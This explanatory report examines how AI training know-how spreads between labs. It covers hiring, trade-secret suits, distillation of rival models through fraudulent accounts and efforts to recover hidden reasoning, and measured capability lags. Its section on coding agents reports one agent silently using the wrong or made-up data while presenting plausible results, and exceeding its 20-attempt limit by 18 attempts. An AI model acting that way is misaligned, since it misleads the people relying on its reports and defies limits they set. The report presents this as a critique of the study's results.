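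Early nuclear weapons programmes offer some evidence that missing know-how delays attempts to copy a method. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet copy was not ready to test until August 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project, but still took more than five years to build a bomb after deciding to do so in January 1947. But both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay.

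The argument is weaker for AI because the experiments are software. A team can rerun a small experiment hundreds of times, change one setting at a time and keep an exact record of each result. A newcomer can therefore acquire judgement quickly, and experienced teams can write much of theirs down. Meta published the logbook in which its engineers recorded the problems they had while training OPT-175B and what they did about them. Hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months.

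The largest training runs are more like bomb tests. They are rare and expensive, and small trials do not always predict their results. Microsoft discovered this when its preferred data mixture lost its advantage at scale. Experience is valuable because a team cannot afford many failed runs.

Cottier's estimates suggest that money can partly replace that experience. To reproduce GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million for compute, a team would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failed runs, so it would have needed only about four people, with two years of experience between them in training models of at least a billion weights. Tacit knowledge thus protects a leader more against rivals that are short of compute than against rich ones, which can afford to repeat its mistakes.

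### Coding agents that reproduce papers

AI agents could further reduce the need for human know-how. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, April 2026) tested this on eleven published algorithms from fields such as bioinformatics, network security and image analysis. ChatGPT's research tool found most of the papers. Claude Code then received each paper, with instructions to reproduce one of its results and improve on it in up to 20 attempts.

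Claude Code reported an improvement in all eleven cases, each within one working day. A program for combinatorial optimisation ran 193 times faster than the original, and a program for finding patterns in data ran 6.4 times faster. Some improvements came from a new algorithm and others from a better way of storing the data.

The results are preliminary. Suwannik did not audit the code or run it independently, and each result covers one measure on one dataset. Some versions improved on that measure but did worse on others. In some cases the agent used the wrong data file or made-up data and produced plausible results without mentioning the problem. With one algorithm, the agent had not beaten the original after the 20 attempts it was allowed, so it ignored the limit and made 18 more.

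The selected papers were also unusually easy to reproduce. The search criteria called for public code and data, and for programs that could finish on two datasets within 30 seconds. Twenty such runs take at most ten minutes, while 20 consecutive month-long training runs would take well over a year. The network security experiment was closer to what a company studying a rival would face, because the original simulator was proprietary. Claude Code built a simplified substitute and reported that its method more than doubled the success rate, but Suwannik acknowledges that this is not a rigorous comparison with the original.

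Agents can therefore speed up the parts of a reconstruction that are quick to test, such as writing an algorithm from its description or finding where a paper differs from its code. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need compute to test whether a method works at full scale.

### Hiring people who know the recipe

The quickest way to acquire tacit knowledge is to hire someone who has it. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's work on how models improve with scale. By December 2021 the company had trained a language model with 52 billion weights. Very few organisations had built anything comparable by then, but Anthropic's founders could draw on their experience at OpenAI instead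 of working out the method from a paper.

Researchers have continued to move between the leading laboratories. In 2025 Meta recruited staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, including several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that year that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Hiring data doesn't show what these people taught their new colleagues, or whether the new employer already knew it.

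In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025), a newsletter essay, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that American companies pay so much for one another's staff because they keep their methods secret. Knowledge still circulates between them, he writes, "but at high cost and slowly". He contrasts this with China, where companies publish more and also poach one another's employees. Ng's account is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and several laboratories followed o1 quickly, which suggests that secrecy does not always slow the spread of methods very much.

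Hiring also tends to favour companies that are already ahead. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for living costs. People sometimes leave richer laboratories for poorer ones, such as OpenAI for Mistral, but many also move the other way.

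### What the trade-secret suits have established

Companies in California have few ways to stop an employee from joining a competitor. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters's *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring even hundreds of a rival's staff is legal there, but that using confidential documents they brought with them would be illegal. AI companies have therefore turned to trade-secret suits. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute these suits to competition for engineers and to weak legal protection for AI technology outside trade-secret law.

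| Case | Main allegation | What the court has done |
|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Xuechen Li (August 2025) | A departing engineer took secrets about the Grok chatbot | Restricted the engineer temporarily in September 2025 |
| xAI v. OpenAI (September 2025) | OpenAI obtained xAI's secrets through people it recruited | Dismissed the case in February 2026 and again, permanently, in June |
| Two data-labelling companies (injunction in April 2026) | One obtained the other's confidential data by interviewing and hiring an employee | Barred use of the data while the case continues |
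| Apple v. OpenAI (July 2026) | OpenAI used former Apple staff to obtain hardware secrets | Indicated in October 2026 that it would probably grant an injunction |

The xAI cases are the most relevant to training methods. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li, one of its early engineers, included claims of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets and fraud. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegations that Li sold about $7 million of shares, resigned three days later and then admitted the theft in writing. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried about self-incrimination because a criminal case was possible. Li denies wrongdoing, and such an order does not establish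 that a theft took place.

xAI's separate suit against OpenAI first focused on departing employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version because it showed that eight people had left for OpenAI at about the same time but identified no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI then focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, alleging that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to learn what Li knew about them.

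Lin dismissed this version too, in June 2026, and barred xAI from filing it again. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates to discuss earlier work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. The court ruled that xAI's allegations were insufficient, but did not decide whether any knowledge changed hands.

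Apple has had more success so far, but its case is about designing and manufacturing devices rather than training AI. At a hearing on 14 October 2026, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was more sceptical of Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that might contain its secrets. The same day, Mendes reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues. OpenAI denies having or wanting Apple's secrets, and has accused a former employee who returned to Apple of taking more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files. Neither side had proved its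 allegations by then.

Many such cases end without a finding. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that Apple settled its earlier suit against the chip company Rivos, and that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, settled its suit against Uber.

Even a company that can prove an engineer took its files may struggle to prove that a rival used them, a difficulty the law firm Beck Reed Riden discusses in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A copied passage may be visible in source code, but a trained model's weights contain no readable record of where its developers learned a particular setting. Knowledge of failures is even harder to trace, because a new employee who advises against an experiment that failed at a previous company can save months of work without leaving any sign in the finished model.

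## Copying capabilities by training on a rival's outputs

A developer that can't hire a rival's engineers can often still buy access to the rival's model. It can send the model thousands or millions of tasks, save the answers and train its own weaker model on them. This is called distillation. Large developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission, and Anthropic alleged that this happened on an enormous scale.

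### What the pupil learns from

To train an agent this way, a developer needs complete records of tasks. Suppose the teacher is repairing the program that crashes when it opens an empty file. The record contains the teacher's reasoning about the fault, the command it issued to search the code, the search results, its next piece of reasoning, and so on up to the final patch. Training then makes the pupil better at predicting each token the teacher wrote, given everything before it:

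loss = −Σ ln π(*y*ₜ | everything before *y*ₜ).

Here *y*ₜ is a token the teacher generated and π is the probability the pupil gives it. A token the pupil gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave a 10% chance adds 2.3. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the pupil would have differed from the teacher. Developers normally leave tool results out of the sum because the pupil only has to respond to them.

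Epoch AI notes that calling this "distillation" is a loose use of the word. In the original form of distillation, the student model is trained to match the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas a customer usually receives only the text.

The records show how the teacher repaired the program, but not the tasks, graders and failed runs that went into training the teacher. A company that has distilled a rival's model still does not know how to make the next one, so it has to collect new records whenever the rival improves. It also needs its own supply of tasks to give the rival's model.

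A pupil's developer can also have the teacher score each of the pupil's attempts, and use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A score conveys much less information per request than a full record, but it lets the pupil learn from its own attempts. The teacher can also write new training tasks or clean up data from other sources.

The reasoning is often the most valuable part of a record, because the pupil can learn from it why the teacher chose each action. OpenAI and Anthropic hide or summarise their models' reasoning partly for this reason, and several of the 2026 accusations are about attempts to recover the hidden reasoning.

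### Tests with a willing teacher

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME, on a set of mathematics problems called MATH, and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond:

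| Model | Weights in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen pupil | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen pupil | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen pupil | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen pupil | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest pupil kept 91% of its teacher's AIME score, and the smallest kept 36%. How much a small pupil loses depends heavily on the test. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, still solved most of the MATH problems, but it did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. The pupils differed in training as well as size, because DeepSeek started the two smallest from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

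For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's outputs worked far better than reinforcement learning alone. With only reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had brought the same 32-billion-weight base model to just 47% on AIME, and the *DAPO* project had brought it to 50%.

These are tests of answering questions. For agents, the closest equivalent is the bug-fixing model of Song and colleagues, which gained most of its skill from records of stronger models' work. Both projects had advantages that a rival collecting records covertly may lack. DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, and Song and colleagues could run the stronger models as often as they liked and keep only the repairs that passed the tests.

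Lambert says that researchers who build open collections of reasoning records have repeatedly failed to find that the strongest model makes the best teacher. In July 2026 the best such collection still came from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and replacing it with much stronger teachers had not produced better student models. Nobody knows why, but one possibility is that the base models in these experiments had already seen so much Qwen-like reasoning that they could not easily learn another style. Lambert is unsure whether even unlimited reasoning records from Claude would improve Olmo, an open American model.

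### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made the first large set of accusations. The company said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the three companies had gained access through resellers that run large networks of such accounts.

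The three companies appeared to seek different capabilities. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and others had it grade answers against a rubric. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million exchanges, on subjects such as tool use, coding and operating a computer. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, mostly on coding agents and coordinating tools.

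Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that account is right, a developer can start trying to learn from a rival's model within a day of its release. MiniMax would still have had to train on the outputs it collected, test the resulting model and release it.

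The numbers were much larger in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which the company published in September and which accuses seven Chinese laboratories. It gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | How the company allegedly used Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning records for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
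| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Answering its own customers and saving the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | The same, for users of certain coding harnesses |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Extracting and cleaning reasoning, grading, writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Redoing its own users' coding sessions |

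DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its total in the February disclosure. Anthropic's count for Alibaba also grew. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 640,000 a day, less than half the rate in the September report. Alibaba may have increased its use of Claude over the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more accounts to it.

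Three of the companies seem to have used their own customers' requests as tasks. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they had come from Kimi. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model and later replayed the sessions through Claude. Real requests cover more of what users want than tasks developers could invent, but in these cases sending them to Claude also exposed private data to Anthropic.

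The other two laboratories may not have sent Claude many requests themselves. SenseTime allegedly bought records from vendors who had saved other people's conversations, and MiniMax allegedly set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic's totals leave out records that companies acquired this way, so a provider that counts traffic from suspicious accounts will miss some of the distillation.

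Some of the reported uses go beyond distillation. Alibaba had Claude help build training environments and research model architecture, and SenseTime had it write the distillation software and monitor training runs. This engineering work helped the companies develop their own methods for building models without revealing Anthropic's methods.

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September, saying that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of suspicious activity. The users had induced its models to reproduce reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company noticed a few suspicious requests on 1 July, then 16,000 from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. The company said it did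 not know whether all of the activity was connected.

### How much text this amounts to

DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged around 5,000 tokens, which makes about 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many. Spread over 13 million exchanges, that is roughly 7,700 tokens each:

13,000,000 × 7,700 ≈ 100 billion.

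Epoch AI reached its total by assuming at least 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, but the length is a guess. The count is also misleading for agents, because each exchange repeats the conversation so far. If each exchange adds 3,000 new tokens, as in the earlier online-shop example, 13 million exchanges would contain about 39 billion tokens of distinct text, some of it tool results. If MiniMax had thrown away nine-tenths of that as repetitive or wrong, it would still have had about as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

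At the same 7,700 tokens per exchange, the smaller campaigns collected much less data than the R1 set. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure come to about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of that set, and the 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted in two days come to about 120 million, or 3%. Collections of that size might improve a particular skill, but they are unlikely to account for a whole model. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. That is plausible given the R1 results, but Anthropic has not published the figures.

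### Denials and doubts

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. After the White House accused foreign companies of distillation in April, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims "groundless" and an attack on China's progress in AI (quoted in Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's Commerce Ministry said similar charges by US officials had no basis in fact or law (reported in Caixin, 2026, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*).

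Chen and Zhang of the state-run newspaper Global Times also interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian argued that distillation is a standard technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian and others accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, pointing out that it agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had trained Claude on pirated copies of their books. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether MiniMax or Alibaba collected Claude's outputs.

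The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies for customers. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and argued in its February statement that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. The company would like people to believe that Chinese laboratories depend on Claude. Tian isn't neutral either, because Anthropic accused SenseTime too, three months after the interview.

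The claim that Chinese companies collected large numbers of outputs from American models has fairly good support. Anthropic says it matched request data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same behaviour on their own platforms. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. US agencies named six companies in a joint advisory and traced the activity back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The denials don't address these details. But outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot.

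The claim that these outputs explain the quality of Chinese models is much weaker. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and US officials accused it of stealing American technology. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers replied that nobody had shown evidence of this, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The surge that OpenAI detected on 24 and 25 July cannot have contributed to the first version of K3, which was already available by then, but some of the 23 million Claude exchanges might have.

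Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers distillation a real problem that the US government should help address. But in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026), he argues that the gap between K3 and the best American models is now too narrow for distillation alone to explain. He also credits the talent and resources China devotes to AI. Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand add that if training on a stronger model's outputs were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs.

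The number of exchanges also doesn't predict which company has the best model. Alibaba accounts for about 80% of the September total, yet Lambert and Brand ranked Moonshot and Zhipu AI above it in July. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counted different companies over different periods and the ranking is subjective. Still, if distillation were the main source of quality, Alibaba's models should have stood out.

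Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu AI worked on hacking skills by making security exercises from public data and collecting solutions from another American laboratory's best model. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Mythos model at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos, which is not open to the public, so Zhipu seems to have come close to it using another model's outputs, its own training, or both.

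### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of broad ability with several times less compute, but the evidence is patchy. In the R1 experiment, the distilled models' scores on GPQA Diamond matched those of models that had used several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, they matched models that had used hundreds of times as much or more. These figures differ so much that relying on any one test could mislead.

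Two broader comparisons suggest that distillation lets a model perform similarly with several times fewer training tokens or weights. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on a range of tests after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by their speed. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

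If distillation cuts the compute needed to a quarter, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could perform as if it had four-tenths, and the leader's advantage would shrink from 10 times to 2.5. Epoch AI therefore expects distillation to narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The leader can also distil its own largest models into cheaper ones, so only part of the saving helps the follower catch up. A leader can reduce the follower's benefit further by keeping its best model for internal use or selected customers.

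A distilled model may also look more capable than it is. If its developer trains it on a rival's outputs for the kinds of task found in well-known benchmarks, its scores on those benchmarks will rise more than its general ability.

### Why the pupil still has to practise

Imitation is fragile over long tasks. The records show what the teacher did in situations that the teacher got itself into, but the pupil makes its own mistakes and ends up in situations that the records never covered. If it goes off course in this way at 2% of steps, the chance that it is still in familiar territory after 50 steps is

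0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

Reinforcement learning addresses this by having the pupil attempt whole tasks itself and recover from its own errors. It can also make the pupil better than its teacher, which imitation rarely does. Lambert therefore sees distilled records as a way to get an agent started in a domain, with most of the later improvement coming from large-scale reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation has become less important as Chinese models approach the frontier and training shifts towards reinforcement learning.

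The experiment by Song and colleagues seems to contradict this, since training on the records improved their model by about 52 percentage points and reinforcement learning by fewer than 4. But their research team had limited compute, and they started with a weak agent and much stronger teachers. A company whose model is already close to Claude has less to gain from Claude's records and can do far more reinforcement learning. Neither result settles how much each method contributes at the frontier. A fair test would train the same model with and without a rival's outputs, but Brand doubts that any laboratory would publish such a test, because the laboratory would have to reveal how it got the outputs.

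Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter *Stratechery* argues instead that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a Chinese laboratory can use the best American models to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replies that this would be too slow and expensive. A large training run involves millions of attempts, and he recalls one company reporting 20 to 40 million for its final run. The grader also has to keep up with the chips that generate the attempts, so developers prefer a small, fast model running beside them.

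The figures for early 2026 support Lambert on this point. Even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure for grading, they would have covered less than 1% of a run with 20 million attempts. A laboratory could still use that many exchanges to train its own small grader to imitate Claude's judgements, then run the grader as often as it likes. The 2026 reports show that several companies wanted Claude's judgements, but not whether they used them to train graders.

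Even with distillation, a developer therefore has to build environments, run large numbers of attempts and find tasks that are still hard for its model. Lambert estimates that when OpenAI or Anthropic becomes unusually good at some narrow kind of work, a follower that collects examples of it can gain a few months in that domain.

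## How many months capabilities take to reach other developers

However a method spreads, customers and governments mostly notice how soon one developer's models match the capabilities of another's. Estimates of this lag for models released in 2026 range from about two months to eight, and a single model's lag can vary widely between tests.

### How to calculate a lag

Suppose a developer releases a model on date *D* and it scores *S* on a test. If *T* is the earliest date on which a leading model scored *S* or more, then

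lag = *D* − *T*.

The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this formula to scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the company's Intelligence Index in June 2026, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how much later Zhipu reached GPT-5.4's level, and it doesn't predict how long Zhipu would need to reach 60.

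The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave each model 70 tasks that each test one skill, such as attacking a website or breaking encryption. Eighteen need only a technical background, while the hardest eight need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

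AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025. That is a lag of 6.7 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on the narrow tasks and the range were further apart. It was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been among the best models at hacking.

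AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

*p* = σ(θ − δ),

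where σ is the same function that appears in the DPO loss. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would go from 50% to about 91%.

These studies produced five different estimates for GLM-5.2:

| Test | Leading model with a similar score | Lag |
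|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, all benchmarks | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.1 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6.7 months |

Zhipu's own description implies a shorter lag than any of these. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was then two months old, and that of Opus 4.8.

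### General ability

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points.

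Four months may be too low. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 8 points represents

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

of progress. The strict formula also gives longer lags for some of the models in Epoch AI's data. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed by 18 November, at least five months before.

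A tiny difference in score can change these estimates by months. In the same data, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just below GPT-5's 150.00 from August 2025, so it was eight months behind. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been measured against Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45. That lag would have been less than five months. Yet the confidence interval for GLM-5.1's score is more than nine points wide.

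This is because leading models arrive in jumps, and a follower's score rarely matches one of them exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. Comparing the follower with the next leading model above it makes the lag look too short, and comparing it with the one below makes the lag look too long. scaling01 prefers the third way, which is to fit a smooth trend line to each group's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

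The measured lag also depends on which groups are compared. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This average covers a longer period than the four-month figure for open-weight models. It also leaves out American open-weight models, some of which were close to the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024 by one measure, while yaroslavvb puts DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024.

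Estimates can differ widely even for one model. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May, whereas yaroslavvb calculated a lag of only 2.2 months. The two used different benchmarks and combined them differently, so neither figure is simply an error. Both those who argue that Chinese developers have caught up and those who argue that they haven't can therefore cite a credible estimate.

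Kimi K3 produced a similar disagreement in July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* relays an argument by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the familiar lag of six to eight months no longer held. K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very recent, on Artificial Analysis's scores. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind and probably about six, partly because it seemed likely to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

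### When the lag starts and stops

The most recent general measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses a different Artificial Analysis scale, designed for comparing models over long periods. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days before the measurement. The leading model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

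Both figures are correct, but people often compare them as if they measured the same thing. The first is the lag at release. The second is the age of the best ability that anyone can download today, which grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

The date at which the lag is measured explains part of an apparent conflict over how far open-weight models trail in hacking skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162. Counting back from October gives a lag of six or seven months. But GLM-5.3 was available by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier,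 Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. At release it was therefore less than five months behind GPT-5.5, which is within AISI's range of four to seven months. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores on this index rest on only a few tests.

The measured lag also depends on whether we date a model from when its developer first sells access or from when it publishes the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, weeks before it published the weights. The later date matters to people who want to download the model, but the earlier one is better for measuring how recipes spread, because Moonshot must already have known how to build the model by then.

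It is less clear whether lags are shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. In yaroslavvb's data, the lag peaked in late 2024 and then fell to 2–3.5 months. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months to four. Raschka's figures go up and down, with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The lag has probably shortened for the best Chinese developers since early 2025, though, as thezvi points out, developers also make more progress in a month than they used to.

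### Why long tasks give longer lags

An agent that attacks a network has to complete many steps in a row, so small differences between models add up. If one model completes each step 99% of the time and another 97%, they look almost identical on a test of single steps. Over 32 steps their chances of finishing are

0.99³² ≈ 72% and 0.97³² ≈ 38%.

This calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that a model cannot recover from a mistake, which is too simple for a real attack. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. That looks more like a single difficult step than a build-up of small errors. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also gives its range results less weight than its narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

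Another approach measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of one such study, reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, and that Zhipu's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the leading models. That is one doubling, so GLM-5 could handle hacking tasks about half as long as they could.

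General scores can hide such differences because they give weight to older, easier tests. On the three mathematics benchmarks that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 and all four comparison models scored at least 95%, so the tests hardly separated them. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one fixed set for all models is a mistake. A new test can reveal a gap that old ones no longer show. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models in September 2026 were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

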